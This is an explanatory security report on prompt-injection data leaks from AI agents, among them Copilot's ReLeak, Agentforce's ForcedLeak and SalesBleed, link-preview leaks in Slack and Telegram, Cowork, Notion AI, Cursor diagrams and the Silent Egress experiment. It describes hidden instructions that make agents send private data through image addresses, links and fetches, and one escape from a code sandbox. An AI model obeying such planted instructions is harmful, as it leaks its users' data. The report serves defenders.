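**The code path** (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's ability to write and run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, rather than an image or a link. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that Microsoft's documentation said allowed no network traffic in or out. This amounts to an allowlist with no entries. The researchers found a way past the restriction, and the code sent the data directly to an outside server. Other agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can use the same code feature, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw affected them.

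Cato reported the leaks between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date of each fix. Microsoft closed the code path first, on 17 September, four to seven weeks after Cato's report. It rated that flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. The other two paths stayed open until November, and the image path took the longest to close, at least 12 weeks.

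| Leak | What made the request | Trusted Microsoft service that passed it on | What the user had to do | Microsoft's fix | Known real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image loading in the browser | Teams, or SharePoint if the user had accepted an invitation | Ask Copilot a question | By June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Image loading in the browser | Bing | Click one link | June 2026 | None mentioned by Taler |
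| ReLeak, image path | Image loading in the browser | Bing | Ask Copilot a question | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, file path | Microsoft's background processing of saved files | None; the servers behind OneDrive and SharePoint contacted the attacker directly | Ask Copilot a question | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, code path | Code that Copilot ran | None | Ask Copilot a question | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |

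The statement about real ReLeak attacks is weaker than the one about EchoLeak because it comes from Cato, which can't inspect Microsoft's records or most customers' systems. A company could easily miss such a leak, because its network would show only employees' browsers contacting Microsoft or, for the file and code paths, nothing.

### Salesforce's expired domain

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales, and its Agentforce product lets companies build AI agents that work with those records. Many companies use Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts a contact form on their website. Whatever a visitor types into the form becomes a new record, so a stranger can get text to the agent without sending anyone an email.

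A list of trusted domains can fail when one of the domains expires and someone else buys it. Noma Security disclosed such a case, called ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's AI agent in September 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in a form submission. When an employee later asked the agent about that record, its answer would include an image whose address contained data from other customer records. Salesforce's content security policy (CSP), which lists the domains that images may load from, would have blocked an image from an unknown server. But one of the listed domains had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5, so requests to that domain went to them.

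A browser can't detect that a trusted domain has changed hands, because CSP compares domain names and has no information about their owners. Salesforce took back the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, a feature it calls Trusted URLs.

### SalesBleed

That safeguard failed the following year. In *SalesBleed*, a report of 24 September 2026, Zenity Labs showed that a submission to the same kind of web form could make an Agentforce agent leak company names, the size of planned deals and other customer data. The attacker did not need a Salesforce account, and nobody at the company had to click anything. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attack got past the filter that removes untrusted addresses from the agent's output. The data then left through a DNS lookup, which can carry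 data in the domain name before any image or page loads.

ForcedLeak definitely leaked data through the display of the agent's answer, and SalesBleed probably did too. Poireault lists the agent's ability to show links and images as one of the ingredients of SalesBleed, and Salesforce closed the leak by repairing the address filter. Both facts suggest that displaying the answer triggered the lookup, since browsers may look up a link's domain before anyone clicks. However, other software that handles addresses can also make lookups, and Poireault does not name the program responsible.

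Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. According to Zenity, an attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

### The kinds of failure

These cases involve different mistakes, and a developer who corrects one may still have the others.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Cases | Remedy |
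|---|---|---|---|
| A service that fetches other addresses | The trusted server makes a second request, to a server that is not on the list | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak's image path | Load images only from a domain that serves stored files and does nothing else |
| Lapsed ownership | Someone else registers a domain that is still on the list | ForcedLeak | Remove unused domains and keep the registration of the others |
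| A gap in filtering | The filter misses an address or acts too late | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, SalesBleed | Check the answer before displaying any of it, and block unlisted requests separately |
| A redirect | The trusted server sends the program on to another address | None of these cases | Check each new destination before contacting it |

In a redirect, the trusted server replies with a new address, and the program then contacts that address itself instead of having a service fetch it. The program can therefore check the new address too. Browsers do this when they enforce CSP, so redirects mainly endanger software that checks only the first address, such as an agent's own tool for opening pages. OpenAI cites redirects as a reason a list of well-known websites would not be enough to protect its agents.

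Redirects weaken a Content Security Policy (CSP) that allows images from only one folder on a server. The limit would keep out most of the domain's other services, but after a redirect the browser checks only the server, not the folder. W3C's standard requires this because a page could otherwise use its own policy to discover where another website had redirected the user. A developer who limits images to one folder therefore also has to make sure that nothing in that folder redirects to a riskier service on a trusted server.

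Services that fetch other addresses are the hardest to find. A simple check of registrations will reveal a lapsed domain, but finding a service that fetches outside addresses requires knowing what every service on a domain does. At a company of Microsoft's size, different teams probably run those services, and any of them could add such a feature after the domain is on the list. Taler recommends reviewing the list for domains that fetch addresses supplied by users, and treats each one as a possible way to leak data.

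Gaps in filtering matter less when a second safeguard works independently. In EchoLeak, the address filter missed the image, but CSP would still have blocked the request if Teams had not been on the list of allowed domains. Similarly, SearchLeak's late filter became dangerous because Bing was an allowed server. Taler notes that SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped the attack. However, an attacker could still combine the remaining two with a new weakness.

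### Has Microsoft made too little progress?

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato's main complaint is that Copilot still could not reliably distinguish outside material from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's prompt injection protections did not block any of the three ReLeak attacks.

Microsoft has a long record of fixing such flaws. In January 2026 it fixed one in Copilot that let a single click expose a user's name, location and details of past chats, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). In May it disclosed three critical Copilot flaws that could expose information and that it had already fixed in its own cloud, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026). It fixed SearchLeak in June. By 19 August it had also fixed CoSnitch,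 another set of flaws that Varonis found, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Together with ReLeak, these make at least nine flaws disclosed in 2026.

Microsoft also gave the May flaws public catalogue numbers, although customers had no fix to install and might otherwise never have heard of them. Rewterz describes this as part of an effort to make cloud flaws more visible. Some of the apparent increase in flaws may come from this increased disclosure.

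Researchers may also keep finding flaws partly because their search methods have improved. Cato used AI agents to find the ReLeak flaws. According to Antipov, the agents, directed by Cato's researchers, wrote tests, studied how Copilot refused them and adjusted the next attempts. A team with such tools could find more flaws even if the product had become safer. Copilot had also gained abilities since EchoLeak, and two of the three paths depended on its writing files or running code. Cato sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it benefits if customers doubt Microsoft's protections.

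The record on images supports much of Cato's complaint. Bing was already on Copilot's image list when Ravia published the list in 2025, after another service on it had passed data on. Varonis then showed that Bing could do the same. Within about ten weeks of Varonis's publication, Cato reported another leak through Bing, which Microsoft didn't close until mid-November. Either the June fix was too narrow, or another part of Bing also fetched outside addresses. The attack Cato reported required no more action from the victim than EchoLeak had, and less than SearchLeak.

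The January leak, which affected the personal version of Copilot, also relied on instructions in a link. Taler was surprised to find that the same technique worked in the business version, where customers would expect stronger protection. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in one product but not the other.

Ravia had argued in 2025 for a more general defence: an email from outside a company should not be able to direct the model to the company's internal data, whatever route the data would take afterwards. Ravia compares the email to a program with few permissions that uses a more powerful program to reach protected files, which is the confused deputy problem again. A safeguard of this kind could have stopped all three ReLeak paths, but it would be difficult to build because people often want an assistant to use internal data when handling outside emails, for example to answer a customer using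 the company's price list.

Microsoft could stop leaks through images without solving that problem, by moving the pictures that Copilot needs to a domain that only serves stored files and taking Bing off the list. With those changes in place, the browser would have blocked the image requests in both SearchLeak and ReLeak, even with Copilot following the attacker's instructions.

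## What happens when an agent posts a link in Slack, Teams or Telegram?

When an agent posts a link in one of these apps, the messaging company's server usually visits the page to build a preview. Any private data in the address then reaches whoever runs the linked site, even if nobody clicks the link. Johann Rehberger warned about this problem with Slack in 2024, and a public test in 2026 found it in Teams, Telegram and Discord too. Slack and Telegram leave previews on by default but let developers turn them off for an agent's messages. The popular agent OpenClaw now turns them off in Slack, but in August 2026 it still left them on in Telegram.

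### From the agent's message to Slack's request

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a web page and post the summary in a Slack channel. The page contains hidden instructions, and the agent knows from an earlier message that the employee lives in London. Following these instructions, the agent ends its summary with the link `https://example.com/London` and posts it. Slack's server finds the link and requests that URL, so "London" appears in the log at `example.com`.

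The agent's computer contacts only Slack, and Slack contacts the attacker. A firewall on the agent's network therefore detects an encrypted connection to Slack, which the company must permit for the agent to post there. Even an allowlist containing only Slack's domains would let the message through. Controls on the reader's device can't stop the leak either, because that device receives a finished preview from Slack. EchoLeak worked in a similar way, through a Teams service that fetched outside addresses for Copilot, although Slack advertises such fetching as a feature.

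To stop the leak without turning off previews, a company would have to check the message's text before it reaches Slack. Deleting the message later does not help, since Slack has already made the request.

According to Slack documentation that Rehberger quoted in 2024, Slack previewed links in apps' messages by default, even in "ephemeral" messages, which only one person can see.

### Rehberger's warning and Anthropic's Slack connector

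Rehberger mentioned link previews as a risk for chatbots in 2023 and demonstrated the problem in August 2024 in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. He had a program post a link to his own website in Slack, and his server logged a visit from `Slackbot-LinkExpanding`. He also showed how developers could prevent the visit with Slack's two preview settings. Willison (2024), in a note with the same title, wrote that he hadn't thought of this kind of leak before, despite writing about prompt injection for two years.

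The next case involved a Slack connector from Anthropic. It was one of several example connectors the company published with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its standard way to connect AI systems to other software. The connector let an agent read and post messages, and it left link previews on.

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes two demonstrations. In one, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a source file that contained hidden instructions. The agent took an API key from the developer's `.env` file and posted it to Slack inside a link. In the other, a user asked the Claude desktop app to summarise a document and post the summary for their team. The document made Claude copy the latest message from a different Slack channel into a link and post the link in a private channel.

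A developer who lets the connector post only in one private channel may decide that the agent is safe to run without supervision. Most AI systems ask for the user's approval before using a tool, but Rehberger thinks many users turn these requests off over time. He also expected some companies to run the connector in automated systems that test and release software, where there may be nobody to ask.

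Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, though he could not tell whether his report was the reason. Anthropic did not plan to fix security flaws in its archived connectors, and it agreed that he could publish. The connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. Rehberger estimated that tens of thousands of installations might be vulnerable, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the true number could be much lower.

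The flaw entered the public catalogue as CVE-2025-34072 on 2 July 2025, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025). The security firm VulnCheck says in its advisory, *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*, that the flaw affects every installation with default settings, and rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Rehberger scored it 7.5. VulnCheck's score includes serious damage to the integrity and availability of other systems as well as data loss, which may explain part of the difference.

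Companies that still use the connector have to fix it themselves or replace it. Rehberger's fix adds Slack's two preview settings to the functions that post messages and replies. He also recommends connectors made by the company whose product they connect to, because that company is more likely to keep maintaining them.

### OpenClaw in Telegram

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people give tasks to through messaging apps. It can read and write files and run commands on its user's computer. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw's default settings for Telegram exposed users to this leak. PromptArmor published a log of a preview request that contained a person's name and an API key.

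An attacker can target the agent without being in the chat. OpenClaw's documentation page *Telegram* explains that by default the user must approve anyone who wants to message the agent privately. This keeps strangers from sending it orders directly, but they can still put orders in a web page that it later reads.

Many people were running OpenClaw by then. The security company Bitsight saw more than 30,000 installations exposed online between 27 January and 8 February, according to *The Agentic Browser Attack Surface You Are Not Thinking About* (Wondrasek, 2026). That count doesn't show how many of them used Telegram.

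### PromptArmor's public test

PromptArmor also set up a website, AITextRisk, where people could test their own agents. If an agent posted a link to the site and the messaging app fetched a preview, the site recorded the request, including the data in the address and the program that sent it. The participant could then "claim" the entry and name the agent that posted the link. People could also report agents whose links had not produced a preview.

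The test has ended, and PromptArmor published the results as charts. Wondrasek writes that Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, accounted for the largest share of preview requests. Apostol also names this pairing in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*. Neither gives a percentage. The table follows Wondrasek's account.

| App | Agent | Reported result |
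|---|---|---|
| Teams | Copilot Studio | At risk, with the largest share of preview requests |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | At risk with default settings |
| Discord | OpenClaw | At risk |
| Slack | The bot of Cursor, a coding assistant | At risk |
| Slack | Anthropic's Claude app | Lower risk |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Lower risk |
| Signal | OpenClaw in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer | Safe |

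One agent is risky in Slack and another is safer, which suggests that an agent's developer can prevent the leak without any change by Slack. OpenClaw's results also vary between apps, so the agent alone does not determine the risk.

The results can't show how common the problem is, because the participants chose to take part and picked which agents to test. Wondrasek attributes the large share for Teams to the number of companies that use it. That may be right, but a few enthusiastic testers at companies with Teams could produce the same result. The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of agents. When Rehberger posted a link to an image in Slack, three different Slack programs requested it.

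Wondrasek goes further and calls OpenClaw in Telegram the riskiest pairing per request. Request counts can't support that ranking because they don't measure how much private data an agent could reach or how easily an attacker could trick the agent.

Reports of risky pairings are stronger evidence than reports of safe ones, because a logged request proves that something fetched the link, even if the participant named the wrong agent. If no request was logged, the agent may not have posted the link properly, or an administrator may have already turned off previews. Another version of the same agent might also behave differently.

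### When the agent is the sender

WhatsApp and Signal make previews on the sender's device, which protects the recipient of a malicious link but doesn't help when the sender is an agent. If the agent's software makes previews the way the ordinary app does, it requests the URL before sending the message. The attacker receives the private data in the URL and learns the IP address of the agent's computer, which Slack's server would have hidden. The only advantage is that the request crosses the agent's own network, where a firewall or an allowlist could block it.

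Yet the test's participants reported OpenClaw as safer in these two apps, probably because the software connecting OpenClaw to them doesn't make previews. The company's server and the recipient's device don't make them either, so nothing requests the address until someone clicks the link. In Slack or Telegram, the server fetches the link unless the developer tells it not to. If this explanation is right, an update that added previews to OpenClaw's WhatsApp messages would create the leak there too.

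### Turning previews off

OpenClaw users can turn off previews in Telegram with one setting in the file `~/.openclaw/openclaw.json`:

```json
{ "channels": { "telegram": { "linkPreview": false } } }
```

PromptArmor reported that its test site stopped receiving data once this setting was in place. The setting may do less for Telegram's newer "rich" messages, which can contain tables and media and are off by default in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's documentation says only that the setting stops Telegram from automatically detecting links in these messages. Anyone who uses them should repeat the test with a link that the agent formats itself.

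To turn off link previews in Slack, a developer has to set both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false. Rehberger suggests that a connector could allow previews for a short list of domains and disable them for all others.

These changes leave the link in the message, where any member of the channel could click it. A connector can reduce this risk by removing links to unfamiliar domains, but it has to do so before it posts any of the text. OpenClaw, for example, can be set to post an early version of an answer in Telegram and edit it while the model is still writing. A filter that checked only the final version would act too late, as Microsoft's did in SearchLeak.

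### Whose default should change?

OpenClaw has changed its default for link previews in Slack. It added settings for Slack previews in May 2026, and by October its documentation page *Slack* listed link previews as off by default. The page gives no default for media previews, so it is safer to set both. OpenClaw's documentation still listed Telegram previews as on by default in August, six months after PromptArmor's report. Telegram lets developers turn previews off for each message, so OpenClaw could change this default without any change from Telegram.

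Slack still fetches and previews posted links by default, so developers have to turn previews off. Telegram also appears to leave the decision to developers, since OpenClaw's users still need a setting to prevent previews.

It is less clear whether Microsoft has fixed the problem in Teams. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of each Microsoft Copilot?*, from around June 2026, still lists insecure previews in Teams as a risk of Copilot Studio and does not mention a fix. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak would not necessarily help, because that attack began with an image on Copilot's own page, whereas here an agent posts a link in a Teams chat. PromptArmor's instructions for turning off previews cover only OpenClaw in Telegram, so companies with Copilot Studio agents in Teams would have to ask Microsoft whether they can do the same.

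Apostol puts most of the responsibility on the messaging companies. PromptArmor says it should be shared, with apps offering preview controls and agent developers either using them or letting users choose. It would also like apps to let people turn off previews for a single chat or channel, so that a company could set aside preview-free channels for its agents.

Agent developers can act soonest where preview controls already exist, as OpenClaw did in Slack. But this requires every developer to know about the problem, and it doesn't help users of software that nobody maintains, such as Anthropic's old connector. Slack could protect those users too by turning off previews by default for all messages that apps post. The default would have to cover messages that an app posts under a person's name, which OpenClaw also supports in Slack. Some harmless bots, such as those that share news articles,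 would lose their previews until their developers turned them back on.

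## What happens when an agent writes emails, documents, diagrams or web pages?

When an agent writes an email, document, diagram or web page, a different program or component often displays it and may fetch remote images that the chat window would have blocked. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such leaks in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, Notion AI and the code editor Cursor, and in the web page previews of Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. User approval did not reliably prevent these leaks, because some products never requested it and Notion AI requested it only after the data had left.

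### Why saved content is harder to control

The company that runs a chat product controls its chat window, so it can block remote images there with a filter or a Content Security Policy (CSP). Those protections don't apply when the agent puts the same text into an email or a file.

Suppose an agent saves a note for a sales team, and the note contains an image with the address `https://example.com/London.jpg`. The chat window shows only a message that the note is ready, so it doesn't request the image. A week later, a colleague opens the note in a program that loads remote images, and the program sends the word "London" to `example.com` when it requests the image. The colleague may never have used the agent, and the person who did may have already closed the chat.

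One recipient's email program may block remote images while another's loads them, and neither can detect that an agent wrote the message. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) points out that an agent's posts in workplace chat stay in the channel's history, where recipients' apps can preview the links. An agent's developer usually can't control what happens after the agent saves or sends something, so the developer has to check for outside addresses first.

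### Email: Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that does office tasks, such as sending email, posting in Teams and editing files. In May 2026 Microsoft offered it through a preview programme. Microsoft says Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions, "like sending an email or posting a message in Teams".

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an exception. When the only recipient was the user, Cowork sent the message immediately, and users had no setting to change this. Such a message could still reveal information to others because it could contain remote images, and opening it in Outlook or Teams triggered requests for those images.

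The image addresses could expose whole files, even those too long to fit in an address, because an address can contain a download link. Cowork can obtain download links for the user's files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and anyone who has such a link can download the file without signing in. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the exposed files contained financial and personal data.

PromptArmor hid its instructions in a skill, a file of directions that a user adds to teach the agent a task. The user then asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork collected the links and sent the user a Teams message containing the images. A user who expanded the task record could see that Cowork had posted a message, but not what it contained.

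The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, which is more capable than some of the models the automatic setting chose. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and exposed more documents. Five trials are too few to give a precise success rate, and the reported trials put the attacker's instructions in a skill, which the agent is supposed to follow. PromptArmor says the instructions could also come from a web page or a connected tool, but the success rate for those sources may be lower.

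An email program that blocks remote images until the reader allows them would prevent the request, but readers have little reason to refuse the images in a message from their own account.

PromptArmor published the finding as a warning about the product's design rather than a report of a single bug, and mentioned no reply or fix from Microsoft. PromptArmor separately reported a flaw that let data leave Cowork's closed environment directly. Willison (2026) wrote about the email finding on 26 May and called preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agents.

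Administrators can stop Cowork from obtaining download links by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site. But people can then open the site's files only in a browser and can't print them or use them in the desktop versions of Word and Excel. The block also doesn't prevent image requests, and Cowork can still read the files, so it could still put a sentence from one of them in an image's address.

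### Documents: Notion AI

Notion is a program for shared notes, documents and databases, and its AI can edit them on request. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a user who uploads a candidate's CV and asks for help updating a hiring tracker. Hidden instructions in the CV make the AI add an image to the tracker, with the tracker's text in the image's address.

Notion saved the edit and the user's browser requested the image before Notion asked whether the user trusted the outside website. The attacker received the data whether the user agreed, refused or ignored the question. In the demonstration, the data included salary expectations, feedback on candidates, details of internal roles and diversity hiring goals.

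Undoing the edit would remove the image from the document but would not recover the data. If the image stayed, colleagues who opened the tracker later could send the same request. The attacker would learn little more from these repeats, because the address would still contain only what the AI originally wrote.

The drafting assistant in Notion Mail, the company's email program, had a similar flaw. It displayed remote images while the user was still looking at the draft. An attacker could reach less data this way, because the assistant appeared to use only the Notion pages that the user mentioned. But if a user asked for an email based on an untrusted page and a private page, the contents of the private page could still leak.

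PromptArmor reported the problem on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives security reports for other companies. HackerOne closed the report five days later as "not applicable", apparently before anyone at Notion had seen it. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and deployed a fix for document edits that night. The published timeline does not mention a fix for email drafts.

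The quick repair suggests that the delay came from how the report was handled rather than from technical difficulty. Someone sorting reports could easily misjudge this one, because the flaw is clear only from the order of events, and a screenshot would show Notion asking for permission, as it should.

### Diagrams: Cursor and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Many AI products can draw diagrams with Mermaid, a notation that turns short lines of text into charts. These two lines produce a box labelled "Buyer" with an arrow to a box labelled "Dealer":

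```
graph TD
  Buyer --> Dealer
```

Language models can write diagram code as easily as any other text, and separate software then draws the diagram. That software may show pictures inside the diagram's boxes, so a filter that looks only for Markdown images in the agent's answer can miss them.

Rehberger found this flaw in Cursor. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* reports that a malicious source file could make Cursor draw a diagram containing a remote image, which Cursor fetched when the diagram appeared in the chat. He showed that this could leak API keys from a developer's project and the notes Cursor had stored about the developer. The attack required no click from the user. The finished diagram appeared all at once, so the user could not notice a long image address while the model was writing it.

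Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. Cursor's developers resolved it a week later and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54132* (2025) was published on 1 August.

The first fix did not cover every way of causing the leak, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61589*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), published on 3 October, describes the same kind of leak in versions up to 1.6, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-61589* reports that the developers closed the remaining gaps in version 1.7. A drawing tool with many features may have several ways to load outside content, so blocking them one at a time can leave some open. Limiting which connections the display component can make would cover them together.

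Adam Logue found a different problem with Mermaid in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could hide instructions in an Office document, and a user who asked Copilot to summarise it would get a diagram that looked like a login button. According to daily.dev's summary of Logue's account, Copilot had searched the user's recent emails and put their contents in the button's link. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the button.

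This attack requires a click, which makes it less dangerous than the one in Cursor, although office workers click login buttons every day. Logue reported it to Microsoft on 15 August 2025, according to Rewterz's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Prompt Injection Flaw Enables Data Theft* (2025). Microsoft responded by removing users' ability to interact with such content in diagrams. With this fix, software does not have to judge which links are safe, and users lose little, since most people want to look at a diagram rather than click on it. Logue received no reward because Microsoft's bounty programme did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time.

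### Live previews of web pages

Some assistants can write a small web page, such as a calculator or a chart, and run it beside the conversation. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* lists HTML pages, Mermaid diagrams and several other formats that ChatGPT can preview. An HTML page can contain scripts, so the chat product has to run code that the model wrote and that a stranger may have influenced.

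Products do this in a sandbox. The chat page contains a frame, which is a window onto a second web page, and the generated page runs inside it. A simple version looks like this:

```html
<iframe sandbox="allow-scripts" src="https://preview.example.net/"></iframe>
```

The `sandbox` attribute removes most of a web page's normal abilities, and `allow-scripts` restores the ability to run scripts. The frame also has a different domain from the chat page, so browsers treat the two as separate websites. This prevents code in the preview from reading the surrounding conversation or using the cookies that keep the user signed in.

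A page in such an isolated frame can still make outbound requests, including loading images from any server, unless another rule, such as a CSP, forbids them. The page can therefore leak private data without reading the conversation if the agent has already written that data into the page's code. For example, if an agent that knows the user's city builds a page containing the image `https://example.com/London.jpg`, loading the image sends the city to example.com even when the isolation works perfectly. A safe preview needs limits on network connections as well as isolation.

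Vendors have set those limits differently. In 2024, Willison found that Python code in ChatGPT's canvas, an earlier version of this feature, could contact any server that accepted such requests, and an attacker could set up a server to accept them. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Artifacts, allowed connections to very few places. OpenAI warned on a help page that code in canvas could cause outside requests, and business administrators could turn network access off. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT may ask the user for permission before a preview connects to outside resources.

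According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security company Check Point found a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that bypassed its network limits. This happened even in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outside connections. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

A month later Parameter, another security company, reported a separate flaw in the same component. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains that code in a preview could affect the main ChatGPT page through another feature in the conversation. An attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation with the normal sharing feature and send someone the link, without having to trick that person's own assistant. If the person was signed in when they opened it, the attacker's code could read their private chats and do anything else their account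 allowed.

Parameter reported this flaw on 18 October. OpenAI gave it its most serious rating and fixed it within eight days. Parameter tested the attack only between separate test accounts and reported no real-world use, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) thought the $5,000 reward OpenAI paid was rather low for such a serious flaw.

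Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes Johann Rehberger's demonstration of a data leak through Microsoft 365 Copilot's web page preview. A user opened a Word document that someone had shared and typed only a greeting to Copilot. Hidden instructions in the document made Copilot find one of the user's emails and build a web page whose preview sent out the email's contents. The preview removed ordinary images but still fetched some other outside content, and Rehberger could get Copilot to open the preview without a click.

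Copilot appears in many Microsoft products, and Rehberger noticed that each site had its own CSP, so the same generated page could be subject to different limits in Excel, SharePoint and Copilot's own chat. The lists of allowed servers were long, and some entries appeared to be test systems or domains added by individual employees. He concluded that CSP was not a reliable barrier for Copilot.

He reported the flaw on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on 5 March 2026. He concluded that companies selling AI components for other websites to embed have to tell the websites' owners if a component depends on the site's CSP to prevent leaks. Otherwise, the owners may assume that the component is safe on any site.

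### When approval comes too late

Asking the user for approval can prevent a leak only if no program contacts the outside server before the user answers. The table shows what each product let the user decide and when the data left.

| Product | What the user could decide | When the data left |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork, message to the user | Nothing, because Cowork sent it without asking | When the user opened the message |
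| Notion AI, document edit | Whether to trust the outside website | Before the user answered |
| Notion Mail, draft | Whether to send the email | While the draft was on the screen |
| Cursor, diagram | Nothing | When the diagram appeared |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, diagram | Whether to click the button | After the click |

Notion's question showed the user the address, including the data from the hiring tracker, whereas Antigravity's misleading prompt had hidden the destination. Notion's user could have recognised the leak and refused, but by then the data had already leaked.

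A user can trigger a leak just by reviewing an email draft. If the email program loads remote images in drafts, opening the draft sends the image request before the user has decided whether to send the email. The same could happen in any approval window that shows a message with its formatting. Microsoft says Cowork shows a preview of an email before the user approves it. No published report suggests that this preview loads remote images, but a developer building a similar window would need to block remote images and show their addresses as text.

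A user can also miss a leak by checking the wrong details. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users to verify the recipients, content and other details before they approve an action. In PromptArmor's attack, the recipient was the user, so checking the "To" line would have found nothing wrong. The data went to the server that hosted the images, which does not appear there. To reveal this, an approval window would have to list the servers that a message's images load from, as well as its recipients.

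Some products let the user approve many actions at once. Cowork's approval button has a "Don't ask again" option, which approves similar actions for the rest of the conversation. Someone who chooses it for a harmless email also approves any later email that the agent writes because of hidden instructions. PromptArmor advises companies to forbid the option for sending email, posting in Teams, scheduling meetings and changing files.

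Cowork can also repeat a scheduled task, such as a weekly review, without the user being present. A malicious skill that affects the task can send the user a new message each time the task runs, and the user may open each one without remembering that an agent wrote it.

When ChatGPT's preview asks the user before connecting, the request waits for the answer, which is better than asking afterwards. But a refusal works only if the sandbox blocks every connection the user has not approved, and the flaw Check Point found removed that guarantee.

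## What happens when an assistant previews or opens links itself?

When an assistant opens a link, the model reads the page's text, which may contain hidden instructions from a stranger. The tool that opened the page can then send private data in the address of its next request. In a 2026 experiment with a small model, hidden instructions caused such a request in 88% of runs. Warning the model reduced these requests somewhat, and limiting the tool to a short list of permitted domains stopped them all. Researchers later reported similar leaks in Anthropic's Claude and Atlassian's Rovo. Anthropic restricted which addresses Claude may open. Atlassian fixed one of two leaks in Rovo, but the other was still open when researchers published it in August.

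### A preview brings text in and can carry data out

Unlike a messaging app, which makes link previews for people, an assistant makes them for the model. If a user pastes a link and asks what the article says, the assistant's software requests the page and adds its title, description and text to the conversation. Some assistants do this for any link that comes up, even one the user only mentioned in passing.

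The page's owner wrote that text and may have put instructions in it. Browsers don't display a page's description, so a user who opens the page may see nothing unusual. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit prompt injection, because the instructions arrive through an automatic feature and the user neither requested nor saw them.

The same fetching ability can then take data out. Suppose a user who has told the assistant that they live in London asks it to summarise `https://example.com/cars`. Hidden instructions on the page tell the assistant to open a second address before it answers. The log at `example.com` would show two requests:

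```
GET /cars
GET /cars/London
```

The user supplied the first web address, which contains nothing private. The assistant composed the second after reading the page, and it reveals to the site's owner where the user lives. The user sees only a summary of the cars.

Blocking remote images or setting a Content Security Policy (CSP) doesn't help here, because the assistant's own tool makes the request. A firewall on the user's network can block that request only if the agent runs on that network.

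### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay built a test agent to measure how often this happens. They used Qwen2.5 7B, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer, and put made-up secrets directly in the text the model could see. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The agent fetched the page automatically, and a separate server acted as the attacker's and logged whatever it received.

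The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, description, main text or link text. The link led to the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions were to send the data either in one request or in several pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

A request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. No requests reached it in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the hidden instructions caused the requests. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of what had happened, so anyone testing the agent only by reading its answers would have missed them.

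Redirects made almost no difference. The model failed more often when the instructions were complicated. A request arrived in 238 of the 240 runs where the instructions asked for everything at once, but in only 185 of the 240 where they asked for pieces.

These figures count requests whether or not they contained a secret, which Lan and colleagues measured separately. The first request contained secret data in 96.7% of runs when the instructions asked for everything at once, but in only 26.3% when they asked for pieces. The researchers treat this drop as evidence that split data is harder to detect, but the small model may also have often sent the wrong thing. They also report a lower figure for the first three requests together than for the first alone, which is impossible under their definition. Their results for split data therefore need caution, but this doesn't affect the main count.

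### What stopped the requests

The researchers then tested each defence 30 times on one combination that had worked in every run: instructions in the page's main text, a direct link and a single request.

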